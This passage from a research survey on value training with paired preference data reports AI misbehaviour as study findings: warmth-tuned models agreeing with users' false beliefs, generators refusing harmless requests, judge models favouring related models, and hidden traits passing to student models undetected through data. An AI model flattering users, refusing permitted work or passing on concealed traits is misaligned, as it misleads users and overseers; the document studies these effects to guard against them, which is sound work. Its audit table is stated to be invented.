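The 0.18 also may not come entirely from the values. Any further training changes a model somewhat, and a run on randomly chosen pairs would show by how much. The test makes two values compete in every scenario, so a gain for one usually means a loss for the other, and a model that improved on everything at once would show little change.

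### Predicting spillover before training

Training and testing a model for every combination of values is impractical, so Liu and colleagues looked for a way to predict G in advance. They used several methods to compute the similarity between each pair of values, then correlated those similarities with the measured spillover.

The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one affected the other, with a correlation of 0.05. This may be because values about the same subject can conflict. For example, one value on the list is giving clear answers without unnecessary hedging, and another is acknowledging uncertainty instead of stating unsupported claims as fact. Both are about confidence, but a model that moves towards the first may well move away from the second.

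Methods that use the model's activations did much better, and the best reached 0.45. In the simplest, the base model is instructed to write up to 1,000 responses supporting a value and as many opposing it. These responses give a steering vector for each value, and the cosine similarity between two values' vectors is the prediction. Comparing the same responses as text also predicted much better than the descriptions did, so examples of a value in use evidently contain information that its definition lacks.

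A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings, so vector similarity can suggest which side effects to test first but can't replace the tests. The highest correlation any similarity measure could reach here is about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. Comparing vectors takes little extra work for a developer who has already written pairs for several values, since vectors from the actual DPO pairs predicted spillover about as well as vectors from the specially written responses.

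Liu and colleagues also used these vectors to sort 266 values that Claude expresses in real conversations, and found four families: attunement to people's feelings, rigour, stewardship of society's long-term welfare, and integrity. When they applied this scheme to the 49 trained values, it grouped those with similar spillover 2.6 standard deviations better than chance, compared with 1.6 for a scheme that draws on Schwartz's theory and 0.95 for an older scheme based on descriptions. The Schwartz circle is therefore some guide to which values will change together in a model, but the four families are a better one.

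### Sets of values that fit together

Developers usually train many values at once. Liu and colleagues define the *coherence* of a set of values as the cosine similarity between two values' vectors, averaged over all pairs in the set. They expected models trained on more coherent sets to hold to their values better under pressure. To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values, with 2,000 preference pairs per value.

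The pressure came from a reply inserted into the conversation as though the model had written it. In one scenario, a user with a frost warning wants a definite yes or no on whether to prune roses today. The inserted reply confidently recommends light pruning and says there is no need to ask a local expert. The user then writes "Tell me more." A model trained to admit uncertainty should now do so, even though it appears to have just given a confident answer.

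Models trained on more coherent sets recovered more often, with a correlation of 0.43 when coherence was computed from activations. Coherence computed from the descriptions had no significant relationship with recovery (0.12). Two other ways of scoring recovery gave correlations of 0.58 and 0.62 with the activation-based measure, so the result doesn't depend on the scoring. The evidence comes from one small model and 64 sets chosen to span nearly the full range of coherence. The relationship would probably be weaker among sets that a developer would ordinarily consider.

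It is also unclear whether coherence itself causes the effect. If six values are similar, the pairs for each also give practice in the other five, so every value in a coherent set gets more training. A more coherent set also isn't always better, because the easiest way to raise coherence is to drop values that conflict with the rest. For example, removing kindness from a set built around candour might produce a model that is rude and very hard to persuade to act otherwise.

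### The Value Alignment Tax

Chen and Shen measure spillover among the ten Schwartz values. Their Value Alignment Tax uses the dataset of scenes and paired actions described earlier. A model rates the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention, and the ratings give each value a score *E* between −1 and 1. The framework then has three parts. For an intervention aimed at value *v*:

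Gain(v) = E_after(v) − E_before(v)

Shift in w per unit of gain = [E_after(w) − E_before(w)] / |Gain(v)|

Coupling R(u, w) = the rank correlation, across samples, between the change in u and the change in w

If a prompt raises security by 0.20 and lowers self-direction by 0.05, self-direction shifts by −0.25 per unit of gain in security. If security had risen by only 0.02, the same loss would give a ratio of −2.5, so the ratio means little when the target value barely changes.

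Coupling measures whether two values change in the same samples, so it can miss a side effect that is the same size in all of them. If self-direction fell by exactly 0.05 in every scene, the loss would be real, but it wouldn't vary and so couldn't correlate with changes in any other value. The overall tax combines the couplings by adding up their squares, dividing by the number of values and taking the square root.

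In the prompting experiments, four models saw two, four or eight examples meant to strengthen security or to weaken power, hedonism or stimulation. Gains, counted as positive when the value moved the intended way, ranged from −0.18 to 0.83, while the tax hardly varied, staying between 0.09 and 0.15. With eight examples against hedonism, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.83 and GPT-4o-mini gained 0.06, but both had a tax of 0.13. Chen and Shen conclude that similar gains can come with quite different taxes, but that is less obvious than how little the tax varies, since most of the differences in tax are close to the measurement's standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02.

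It is also small. By the published formula, a tax of 0.12 means a typical correlation of about 0.04 between the changes in two values. (The paper's plot of scores for individual values implies something nearer 0.13, so the formula and the plot don't quite agree.)

For SFT and DPO, Chen and Shen trained Qwen3-4B to care less about power and measured it at six points during each run.

| Method | Gain | Tax |
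|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 2 to 8 examples | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| SFT | −0.081 to 0.029 | 0.099 to 0.128 |
| DPO | −0.005 to 0.125 | 0.122 to 0.158 |

The paper's text reports a higher gain for SFT, but its figures show a higher gain for DPO. SFT barely weakened power. DPO weakened it more, but with a somewhat higher tax. With longer training, from step 120 to step 348, the gain fell from 0.120 to 0.109 and the tax rose from 0.126 to 0.158. Prompting achieved most of DPO's gain with less coupling. All of these figures measure how the model rates actions, so they may not hold for how it acts.

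### Warmth, validation and accuracy

Some side effects are easier to see in conversation. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters on each of 15 values, including empathy, honesty, deception and violence. For each value, they took existing preference pairs in which a judge model had found the value in exactly one response, marked that response as preferred, and ran DPO. The training sets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy.

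Models trained on one value also expressed related values. Those trained on creativity expressed innovation, and those trained on honesty expressed respect and transparency. On 500 harmful requests, training on empathy, honesty or legality made models refuse more often, while training on deception or violence made them refuse less often. Training on creativity reduced refusals more than training on deception or violence did.

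On a benchmark of 14 humanlike behaviours, the models showed more empathy and gave users more validation whichever value they had learned. Arora and colleagues conclude that value training makes models more validating and sycophantic. The results support the claim about validation better than the claim about sycophancy, because the benchmark counts a reply as validating if it treats the user's feelings and opinions as legitimate, and a model can do that while correcting a mistake.

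The cause is also uncertain, because the models in this test had a system prompt telling them to express the value. In Mistral's chat model, the prompt alone raised the share of texts expressing the target value from 2.8 to 42.9 per cent, while training alone raised it only to 4.5 per cent. The prompt may therefore account for most of the extra validation. Values as different as legality and violence had the same side effect, so the most likely cause is something all the runs share.

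The evidence on warmth is stronger. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 real chatbot replies in a warmer tone without changing their meaning or facts. They fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewrites and asked them questions with verifiable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

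| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat and asks whether it is. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees. The increase of 10 to 30 points in the paper's summary describes the worse cases, since the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points.

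Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a control that the other studies lack. They fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Fine-tuning alone was therefore not the problem. Shorter replies weren't either, because a gap of 7.0 points remained after they adjusted for length.

Arora and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy, which they attribute to using existing preference data instead of synthetic rewrites. But they relied largely on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and four of the five warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study also kept their scores on those tests. Arora and colleagues didn't test how their models respond to users who express sadness or false beliefs. Their training alone had also changed the chat models very little, which made a loss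 of accuracy less likely.

The warmth result is worrying for anyone writing paired scenarios because the training data looked fine. The rewrites were supposed to keep every fact, and a filter that checked them one at a time would probably have passed most of them. People often soften the truth to be kind, so the models had presumably learned to link warmth with agreement from human writing, and training on warmth strengthened both.

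### Telling wanted spillover from unwanted

Chen and Shen count all co-movement as a tax, whether its results are good or bad, because it makes an intervention less precise. The word is misleading because some co-movement is desirable. A model that becomes more honest, for example, ought to become more transparent as well. Chen and Shen report that conformity, tradition and security are often the most strongly coupled values, and present this as agreement with human value structure. These three are neighbours on the Schwartz circle, and Schwartz's theory predicts that neighbouring values will move together. A tax of zero would mean that a model's respect for convention could rise without changing its respect for tradition, which would be odd in a person. The coherence result also suggests that it is an advantage for values to support one another.

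A loss can be wanted too. A developer who trains a model to put honesty before loyalty wants loyalty to lose when the two conflict. Whether a change is welcome therefore depends on the situation, and an average over all situations hides it. The effect of honesty training on loyalty, for example, needs at least these tests:

| Situation | Example | Wanted effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and loyalty conflict | A colleague asks the employee to keep an error from the client | Less loyal |
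| Both favour the same action | The colleague wants help owning up to the client | None, or firmer support |
| Only loyalty is at stake | The colleague needs someone to cover a Friday shift | None |

If the trained model starts advising people not to cover the shift, it has learned to put colleagues last, and the pairs need fixing. The warm models' errors are plainly unwanted by the same standard, because a model can kindly correct a sad person about the shape of the Earth without giving up warmth or accuracy. Liu and colleagues' score combines scenarios where the trained value is at stake with scenarios where it isn't, but the two kinds could be sorted and scored separately.

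Developers should write down the effects they want before training, since they can make almost any shift sound reasonable afterwards. They also need a comparison model trained on the same number of pairs about the same scenes, where the replies in each pair differ in something irrelevant to the value. Changes that appear in both models have nothing to do with the value.

If unwanted spillover appears in testing, further pairs can target it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. On the supporting side of a paired scenario, the model would gently tell the sad user that the Earth is round, while on the opposing side it would agree just as gently that the Earth is flat. Because both responses are equally warm, training on the pair would reward only accuracy. It is not yet known whether a model trained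 this way would stay both warm and accurate.

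## How the generating model's assumptions enter the data

A prompt for a paired scenario leaves most choices to the generating model. If a developer asks for a workplace scene about honesty, the model determines whether honesty rules out silence as well as lies, what a dishonest employee would say, and what kind of office they work in. It tends to make the same choices across thousands of scenarios, which creates patterns in the data that the trained model can learn along with the value. The generating model's assumptions enter the data by at least seven routes. A careful reader can spot some of these in a handful of pairs, but one can't be detected by reading the text.

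### How the model reads the value word

Jin and colleagues could see from their word counts that GPT-4o had taken "security" to mean digital security. Disagreements about how far a value extends are harder to detect. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found several when they asked three models whether 5,000 replies complied with OpenAI's specification. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1 per cent of the replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5 per cent and o3 with 35.5 per cent. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the reply supplied one. o3 passed the reply because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it on the grounds that leaving out two well-established theories made it less accurate.

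If these two models wrote honesty pairs, one might use an omission as the honest example and the other might use the same omission as the dishonest one. A developer couldn't correct for this by learning which model is stricter, because none of the three was strict throughout.

Before generating any data, it helps for the developer to write down about twenty borderline cases, such as a white lie, a half-truth, and staying silent when nobody has asked. The developer and the generating model each label the cases, and the developer adds the ones they label differently to the prompt as worked examples. This settles only the listed cases and perhaps a few similar ones. The three models still interpret OpenAI's specification differently, even though it is already detailed.

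### Opposing sides that nobody would defend

When a model must write against a value and there is little to say for that side, the easiest option is to write a fool or a villain. In the case of the wrong cost table, it might show the employee gloating about having tricked the client. Few dishonest people gloat, and a model that has learned from such examples to reject gloating may still accept an excuse like "the figures were always provisional".

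There is little direct evidence on caricature. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence. GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 everyday situations and marked whether each supports or opposes the act. People agreed with 81 per cent of a sample on average, but some of the reasons were contrived. Only 8 per cent of people agreed that a tenant might owe the landlord a tip out of gratitude, and only 24 per cent agreed that Somali pirates who ransom a ship are pursuing justice.

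Sorensen and colleagues also trained a smaller model on this data and built a system around it that discards irrelevant suggestions. When given ten plainly bad acts and ten plainly good ones, the system offered nothing in favour of the bad acts or against the good ones. This is reassuring about a system that can return nothing, but the usual prompts for paired scenarios require an opposing side every time.

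A developer can let the generating model answer that a scene has no reasonable opposing side, and then drop that scene. For outright lies, the prompt can ask for a motive that a decent person might have, such as fear of losing a job. To check the result, the developer can hide the name of the value and ask a judge model which reply the data rejects and why. If the reasons are mostly rudeness or stupidity, the opposing sides need rewriting. However, a model trained only on close calls may treat an easy case as a close one.

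### Refusals

Safety measures kept many chemical and biological scenarios out of Zhang, Sleight and colleagues' dataset. The gap is easier to miss when a model refuses only one side of a topic. All five OpenAI models in their study refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The essay would be factually wrong, but a developer might want it as the opposing side of an honesty pair. If the generator refuses to write it, the filter discards the incomplete pair, and the finished dataset contains nothing about vaccines. Worse, without a filter, "I can't help with that" becomes the opposing side, and the trained model learns to prefer essays to refusals.

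Models also refuse requests on harmless topics. Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology because of a classifier that guards against biological weapons. Some larger models refused to write Rust code with "unsafe" types, an ordinary feature of that programming language, while smaller models from the same families wrote it.

Refusals are the easiest of these problems to measure if the developer keeps the failed requests and counts them by topic and side. Suppose that out of 500 health scenes, the generator refuses to write 20 honest replies and 140 dishonest ones. The developer loses between 140 and 160 pairs, depending on how many scenes had both replies refused, and nearly all of the missing replies are dishonest ones. Another model can write the missing replies, and to avoid such gaps, Bhatia and colleagues chose a generator that rarely refuses. However, a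 more permissive model may bring its own stance, and some gaps should remain, such as a missing opposing side in scenes about nerve agents.

### The model's usual stance

Chat models have recognisable priorities, so choosing one to generate data is partly a choice of values. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that where the specification left room for choice, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first and Gemini models emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. The differences between companies were less clear on business effectiveness and social equity. Earlier results are consistent with this. Training on the synthetic Alpaca data made Bhatia and colleagues' model take more supportive stances on immigration, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh had least success with users who value dominance.

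Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, traces part of the problem to instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. This training makes models worse at reproducing judgements that vary between people. Models without it can take on more points of view but follow instructions badly, which makes them hard to use as generators. To address this, Sorensen trains models on more than 40 datasets in which the model must work out from context whose judgements or which range of answers to reproduce. This improved both abilities, so a model trained that way would be worth trying as a generator.

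Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested the effect of the generator by having Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Grok-4-Fast and Claude Haiku 4.5 each write 1,000 documents about compassion for animals from the same template. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on each set and report that the choice of generator had substantial effects on the trained model. The generators' stances toward animals are only one possible reason, since a better writer might teach more compassion whatever its stance. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also judged the compassion test, so the models it scored included one trained on its own documents.

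*RoleConflictBench* (2025) tests models on scenarios, written by GPT-4.1, in which a person's social roles make competing demands. It compared GPT-4.1 with other generators and, in contrast to the finding above, concluded that the results don't depend on familiarity with GPT-4.1's style. The two findings are compatible because one concerns testing and the other training. A slant too small to change a test score could still accumulate over a thousand training examples.

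Using more than one model to generate scenarios dilutes the habits of each. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), which tests emotional support, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write scenarios for four of its subjects and GPT-5.4 for the other three. It would be better to have both models write scenarios for every subject, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the generator or the subject. Mixing generators doesn't remove leanings that the models share, such as the cautious, prosocial manner common to most assistants.

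### What counts as ordinary

If the prompt doesn't specify a setting, the model supplies one, usually implicitly. For example, a scenario may assume that any employee can phone a client. In a firm where only senior staff speak to clients, phoning the client would be insubordinate, and the honest course would be to tell the manager. Readers who have worked in offices where anyone can phone a client won't see a problem with the pair.

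*Value Kaleidoscope* includes one of the larger attempts to find out whose values model-written data represents. Three crowdworkers first checked the quality of each item in a tenth of the data. All three approved 91 per cent of the values, rights and duties, and workers suggested a missing one 0.35 per cent of the time. Sorensen and colleagues then recruited 613 people, trying to reach marginalised groups, and showed them 683 items from 100 situations. This second group reported a missing perspective 30 per cent of the time.

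Some of that 30 per cent is noise, since many answers were just "yes" or didn't fit the format. The two groups also answered different questions. The first judged whether an item was reasonable for somebody to hold, while the second said whether they agreed with it and had their own view to add. A high quality rating is therefore poor evidence that people will find their own views in the data.

The study found no reliable differences between demographic groups. Men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective, and straight people were less likely, but these were two results out of 32 tests, and chance alone would produce 1.6 at the usual 5 per cent threshold. This offers limited reassurance, because groups with the same average agreement can object to different items, and agreement with a few items did differ sharply by political orientation. Everyone in the study lived in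 the United States. People wrote the situations, so the study can't show which situations GPT-4 would have treated as ordinary.

A developer can find missing topics by comparing the data with an outside list. Sorensen and colleagues checked their data against 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found matches for all but one. This kind of check shows whether a right is present, but not how often it appears or how sympathetically it is treated. To judge that, the developer needs readers who know the place where a scene is set.

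*SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence, uses keywords from human writing to try to steer its generator away from stock scenes. Each prompt includes ten keywords from a single chapter in a set of 10,000 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The paper argues that this adds no bias because the keywords are only suggestions, the template controls coverage, and people check every scenario. None of these reasons addresses what the books contain. Most of Project Gutenberg's books are in English and old enough to be out of copyright, so the keywords replace the model's defaults with those of Victorian and Edwardian publishers. This may well make the scenes more varied, but a developer who wants scenarios set in present-day Lagos needs writers from Lagos.

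### A judge that shares the assumptions

If a developer filters pairs with the model that wrote them, the filter may approve the very assumptions it should catch, because language models tend to favour their own text, a bias known as self-preference. A similar bias can affect evaluation after training. The trained model has picked up some of the generator's habits, and a judge model related to the generator may score those habits highly. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this second bias.

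GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge these students against one another. Suppose that GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60 per cent of the time when GPT-4o judges, but only 40 per cent of the time when Gemini does. The score compares the related judge's figure with the average of the two:

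(60 − 50) / 50 = 20%

The same calculation for Gemini's student also gives 20 per cent, and the preference leakage score is the average of the two results. With Mistral-7B as the student, the actual scores for GPT-4o and Gemini depended on how closely the judge and generator were related.

| Relation between generator and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The generator had trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
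| Same company and series (GPT-4o writes, GPT-4 Turbo judges) | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series (GPT-4o writes, GPT-3.5 Turbo judges) | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero when GPT-4o was compared with Llama, even though each still judged its own student. One possible reason is that the formula measures only disagreement between the two judges, so a bias they share cancels out. Shared bias is the more worrying case for values because the scores would not reveal it.

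The leakage score fell from 23.6 per cent with SFT to 5.2 per cent with DPO, but I would not count on the lower figure for paired scenarios. In the DPO runs the large models only chose between two responses, whereas a model that generates paired scenarios writes both sides, so the trained model learns from its prose as it does in SFT. Much of the effect comes from style, since rewriting the answers to remove their style cut one score from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. Subjective questions produced more leakage than mathematical ones, and most questions about values are subjective.

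Asking a judge model to watch for answers from related models is unlikely to work. The judges did little better than chance at identifying their own student models' answers, although a small trained classifier told the three students apart 82.4 per cent of the time. In a separate test against human labels, changing GPT-4's prompt barely changed its bias (17.8 before, 18.3 after), while adjusting its scores with a held-out set of examples reduced the bias to 7.3. A sensible minimum is to use a judge from another company and correct its scores against a few hundred human labels.

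### Traits that leave no visible sign

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that could refer to owls, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy came to prefer owls too. The researchers called this effect *subliminal learning* and also found it with computer code and written reasoning. In the same way, a generating model might pass on an unwanted trait through honesty pairs, even if no reader or filter could find the trait in them.

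Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the first model's activations in a consistent direction, much as adding a steering vector would. Fine-tuning on its output shifts the second model's activations in a similar direction. The two shifts are averages over many prompts:

v(teacher) = activations with the trait instruction − activations with a neutral one

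v(student) = activations after fine-tuning − activations before it

In two open models, the teacher's and student's vectors became closely aligned during training, but the similarity was only about 0.1 for a student trained on neutral numbers. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the acquired trait.

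This also explains why some traits don't pass from teacher to student. Among 16 animals, those whose vectors could steer the model directly were mostly the ones that students picked up. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't steer the model, and students didn't pick up those animals. Teacher and student usually have to share a base model because the vector affects the choice of numbers in ways specific to that model's internals. A vector from the model OLMo made numbers written by Qwen harder to predict. Vectors did help with prediction between two versions of OLMo, so closely related models may be similar enough, but that test didn't check whether a trait passed between them.

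The effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they trained small adapters. It was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw it only with adapters. The effect can also depend on the system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' runs, the student model's answers named wolves 50.4 per cent of the time under the system prompt used in training, but 12.9 per cent without a system prompt, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. However, Cloud and colleagues reliably produced the effect through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

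The amount of data is a further limit. Both 2026 studies used 10,000 examples per run, and *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) puts the usual requirement at tens of thousands. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained each adapter on about 137 pairs, which is probably too few. Bhatia and colleagues came closer, with 9,453 pairs. DPO may offer some protection, because its loss rewards only differences between the two sides of a pair, so a trace that appears equally in both should mostly cancel out. This is a guess, since none of the subliminal learning experiments used pairs.

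To look for hidden traits, a developer can train two students on the same pairs, one from a base model related to the generator and one from an unrelated base model, and test both on topics the pairs don't cover. A preference that appears only in the related student may have come from the generator. The simplest remedy is to use a generator from a different model family than the student, but then the developer gives up the model that may have learned the intended values best.

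### Claude as a writer of Claude's training data

Anthropic generates training data with a model closely related to the one being trained. According to its announcement of Claude's current constitution, Claude uses the document to write conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with the constitution's values, and rankings of possible responses, all of which can be used to train future versions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also lists "several Claude models" among its authors.

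One family of models helps to state the values, writes the examples, ranks them and learns from them. If Claude reads "honesty" slightly wrongly, the conversations it writes will contain the misreading, and it will favor that misreading when it ranks them. The next Claude may then learn the misreading and rank the data for its successor. Askell and colleagues argue that narrow training often has broad effects, which is a reason to take small errors seriously. A model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. They also warn that a version of Claude could have harmful values, and that people must be able to correct these values before they spread.

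There are good reasons for the practice too. Kutasov and colleagues got their best results from advice that Claude had rewritten to fit the constitution, and much weaker results without this step. The constitution is public, so outsiders can compare Claude's behaviour with it, and Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts while writing it. If Anthropic trains all of the model's weights, the adapter results suggest that hidden traits are a smaller worry than shared misreadings. The announcement doesn't say how much of the data Claude writes, or whether people or unrelated models check it, so outsiders can't tell how large the risk is.

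### People write slanted scenarios too

Taking situations from people replaces the model's assumptions with theirs. Sorensen and colleagues drew their situations from 1.3 million that people had typed into Delphi, an online demonstration of a model that gives moral verdicts. A disproportionate share was toxic or sexually explicit. The researchers cut that share to 5 per cent, which raised the proportion of distinct two-word sequences from 0.23 to 0.36. People testing a demonstration aren't careful authors, and their situations were still repetitive after this filtering. The largest cluster had 732 situations about stealing bread to relieve hunger, and the next largest had 81 about giving to charity.

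Developers also write their own slant into the template, so switching to a different generating model would not remove it. In their template, Brazilek and Tidmarsh tell the generating model that recent research at Berkeley found that AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human entities, and they ask for an authoritative document with "realistic statistics". This in effect invites the model to make up evidence, which conflicts with the data's purpose of improving a model's values.

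Model-written pairs have an advantage over crowdsourced contributions because a developer can run the same request again with one thing changed. GPT-4 produced all 218,000 values, rights and duties in *Value Kaleidoscope* for $1,043.80, so a second version from another model was affordable even in 2023. Rebalancing the data is also cheap, but it works only on features that someone has thought to label. Sorensen and colleagues could reduce explicit content because they had a classifier for it, but they had none for a topic like bread.

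### An audit of ten pairs

Suppose a developer has a set of dilemmas meant to teach a model to put honesty before loyalty. The developer picks ten at random from the requests sent to the generating model, because the finished set no longer contains the refusals, and runs three checks on each.

- **Swap the sides.** The same model writes the pair again, this time with loyalty as the value to support. The loyal reply should be about as sensible as it was before.
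- **Change the generator.** A model from another company receives the original prompt.
- **Ask people who hold the opposing value.** Five people who usually put loyalty first read the original loyal reply and say whether they could imagine giving it. (Schwartz's survey places "honest" and "loyal" under the same value, benevolence, so the developer has to ask about this directly.)

The results below are invented.

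| Scene | Sides swapped | Second generator | Raters who accept the loyal reply | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague wants until Monday to admit an error to a client | No change | Same two actions | 5 of 5 | Keep |
| A former colleague who was often late needs a reference | No change | Omits the lateness on the honest side | 4 of 5 | Define omission |
| A friend has padded an expenses claim | Loyal reply no longer threatens the accountant, but urges the friend to repay | Urges the friend to repay | 0 of 5 | Rewrite loyal side |
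| A cousin wants praise for a weak business plan | No change | Same two actions | 4 of 5 | Keep |
| A nurse sees a friend give the wrong dose | Loyal reply no longer hides the chart, but helps the friend report it | Helps the friend report it | 1 of 5 | Rewrite loyal side |
| An official asks where a friend without papers is living | Refused again | Writes both sides | No reply to rate | Use second generator |
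| A manager asks whether a friend is looking for another job | Loyal reply still ends by praising openness | No such ending | 2 of 5 | Cut the ending |
| A teammate gave a poor presentation, and the boss wants an opinion | No change | Same two actions | 4 of 5 | Keep |
| A family wants to keep a diagnosis from a grandmother | No change | Same two actions | 5 of 5, but three object to the scene | Rewrite scene |
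| A flatmate broke a lamp, and the landlord asks about it | No change | Same two actions | 4 of 5 | Keep |

Four pairs remain. The reference pair shows two readings of honesty, and the developer has to choose one before generating more pairs. In the expenses claim and wrong dose pairs, the loyal side was a caricature. The swap exposed this because the same model wrote a better loyal reply once loyalty was the value to support. The swap changed nothing in the job search pair because the model praises openness whichever value it is supporting. The second generator showed that this praise was a habit of the model and that the scene didn't require it.

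The scenario about the grandmother's diagnosis passed both checks that rely on models. Three raters objected because it presents the family's wish to keep the diagnosis from her as a lack of courage, whereas in their own families sparing an elderly relative bad news is a normal duty. Both generators' output reflected the same assumption, so comparing them could not reveal it. None of the three checks would find a subliminal trait, because that requires training a model on the data.

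The developer then corrects the prompt and draws ten new requests. If all ten pass, up to about 26 per cent of the set could still be faulty, because at that rate ten sound pairs in a row would occur about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering this limit to 5 per cent requires 59 passes in a row.
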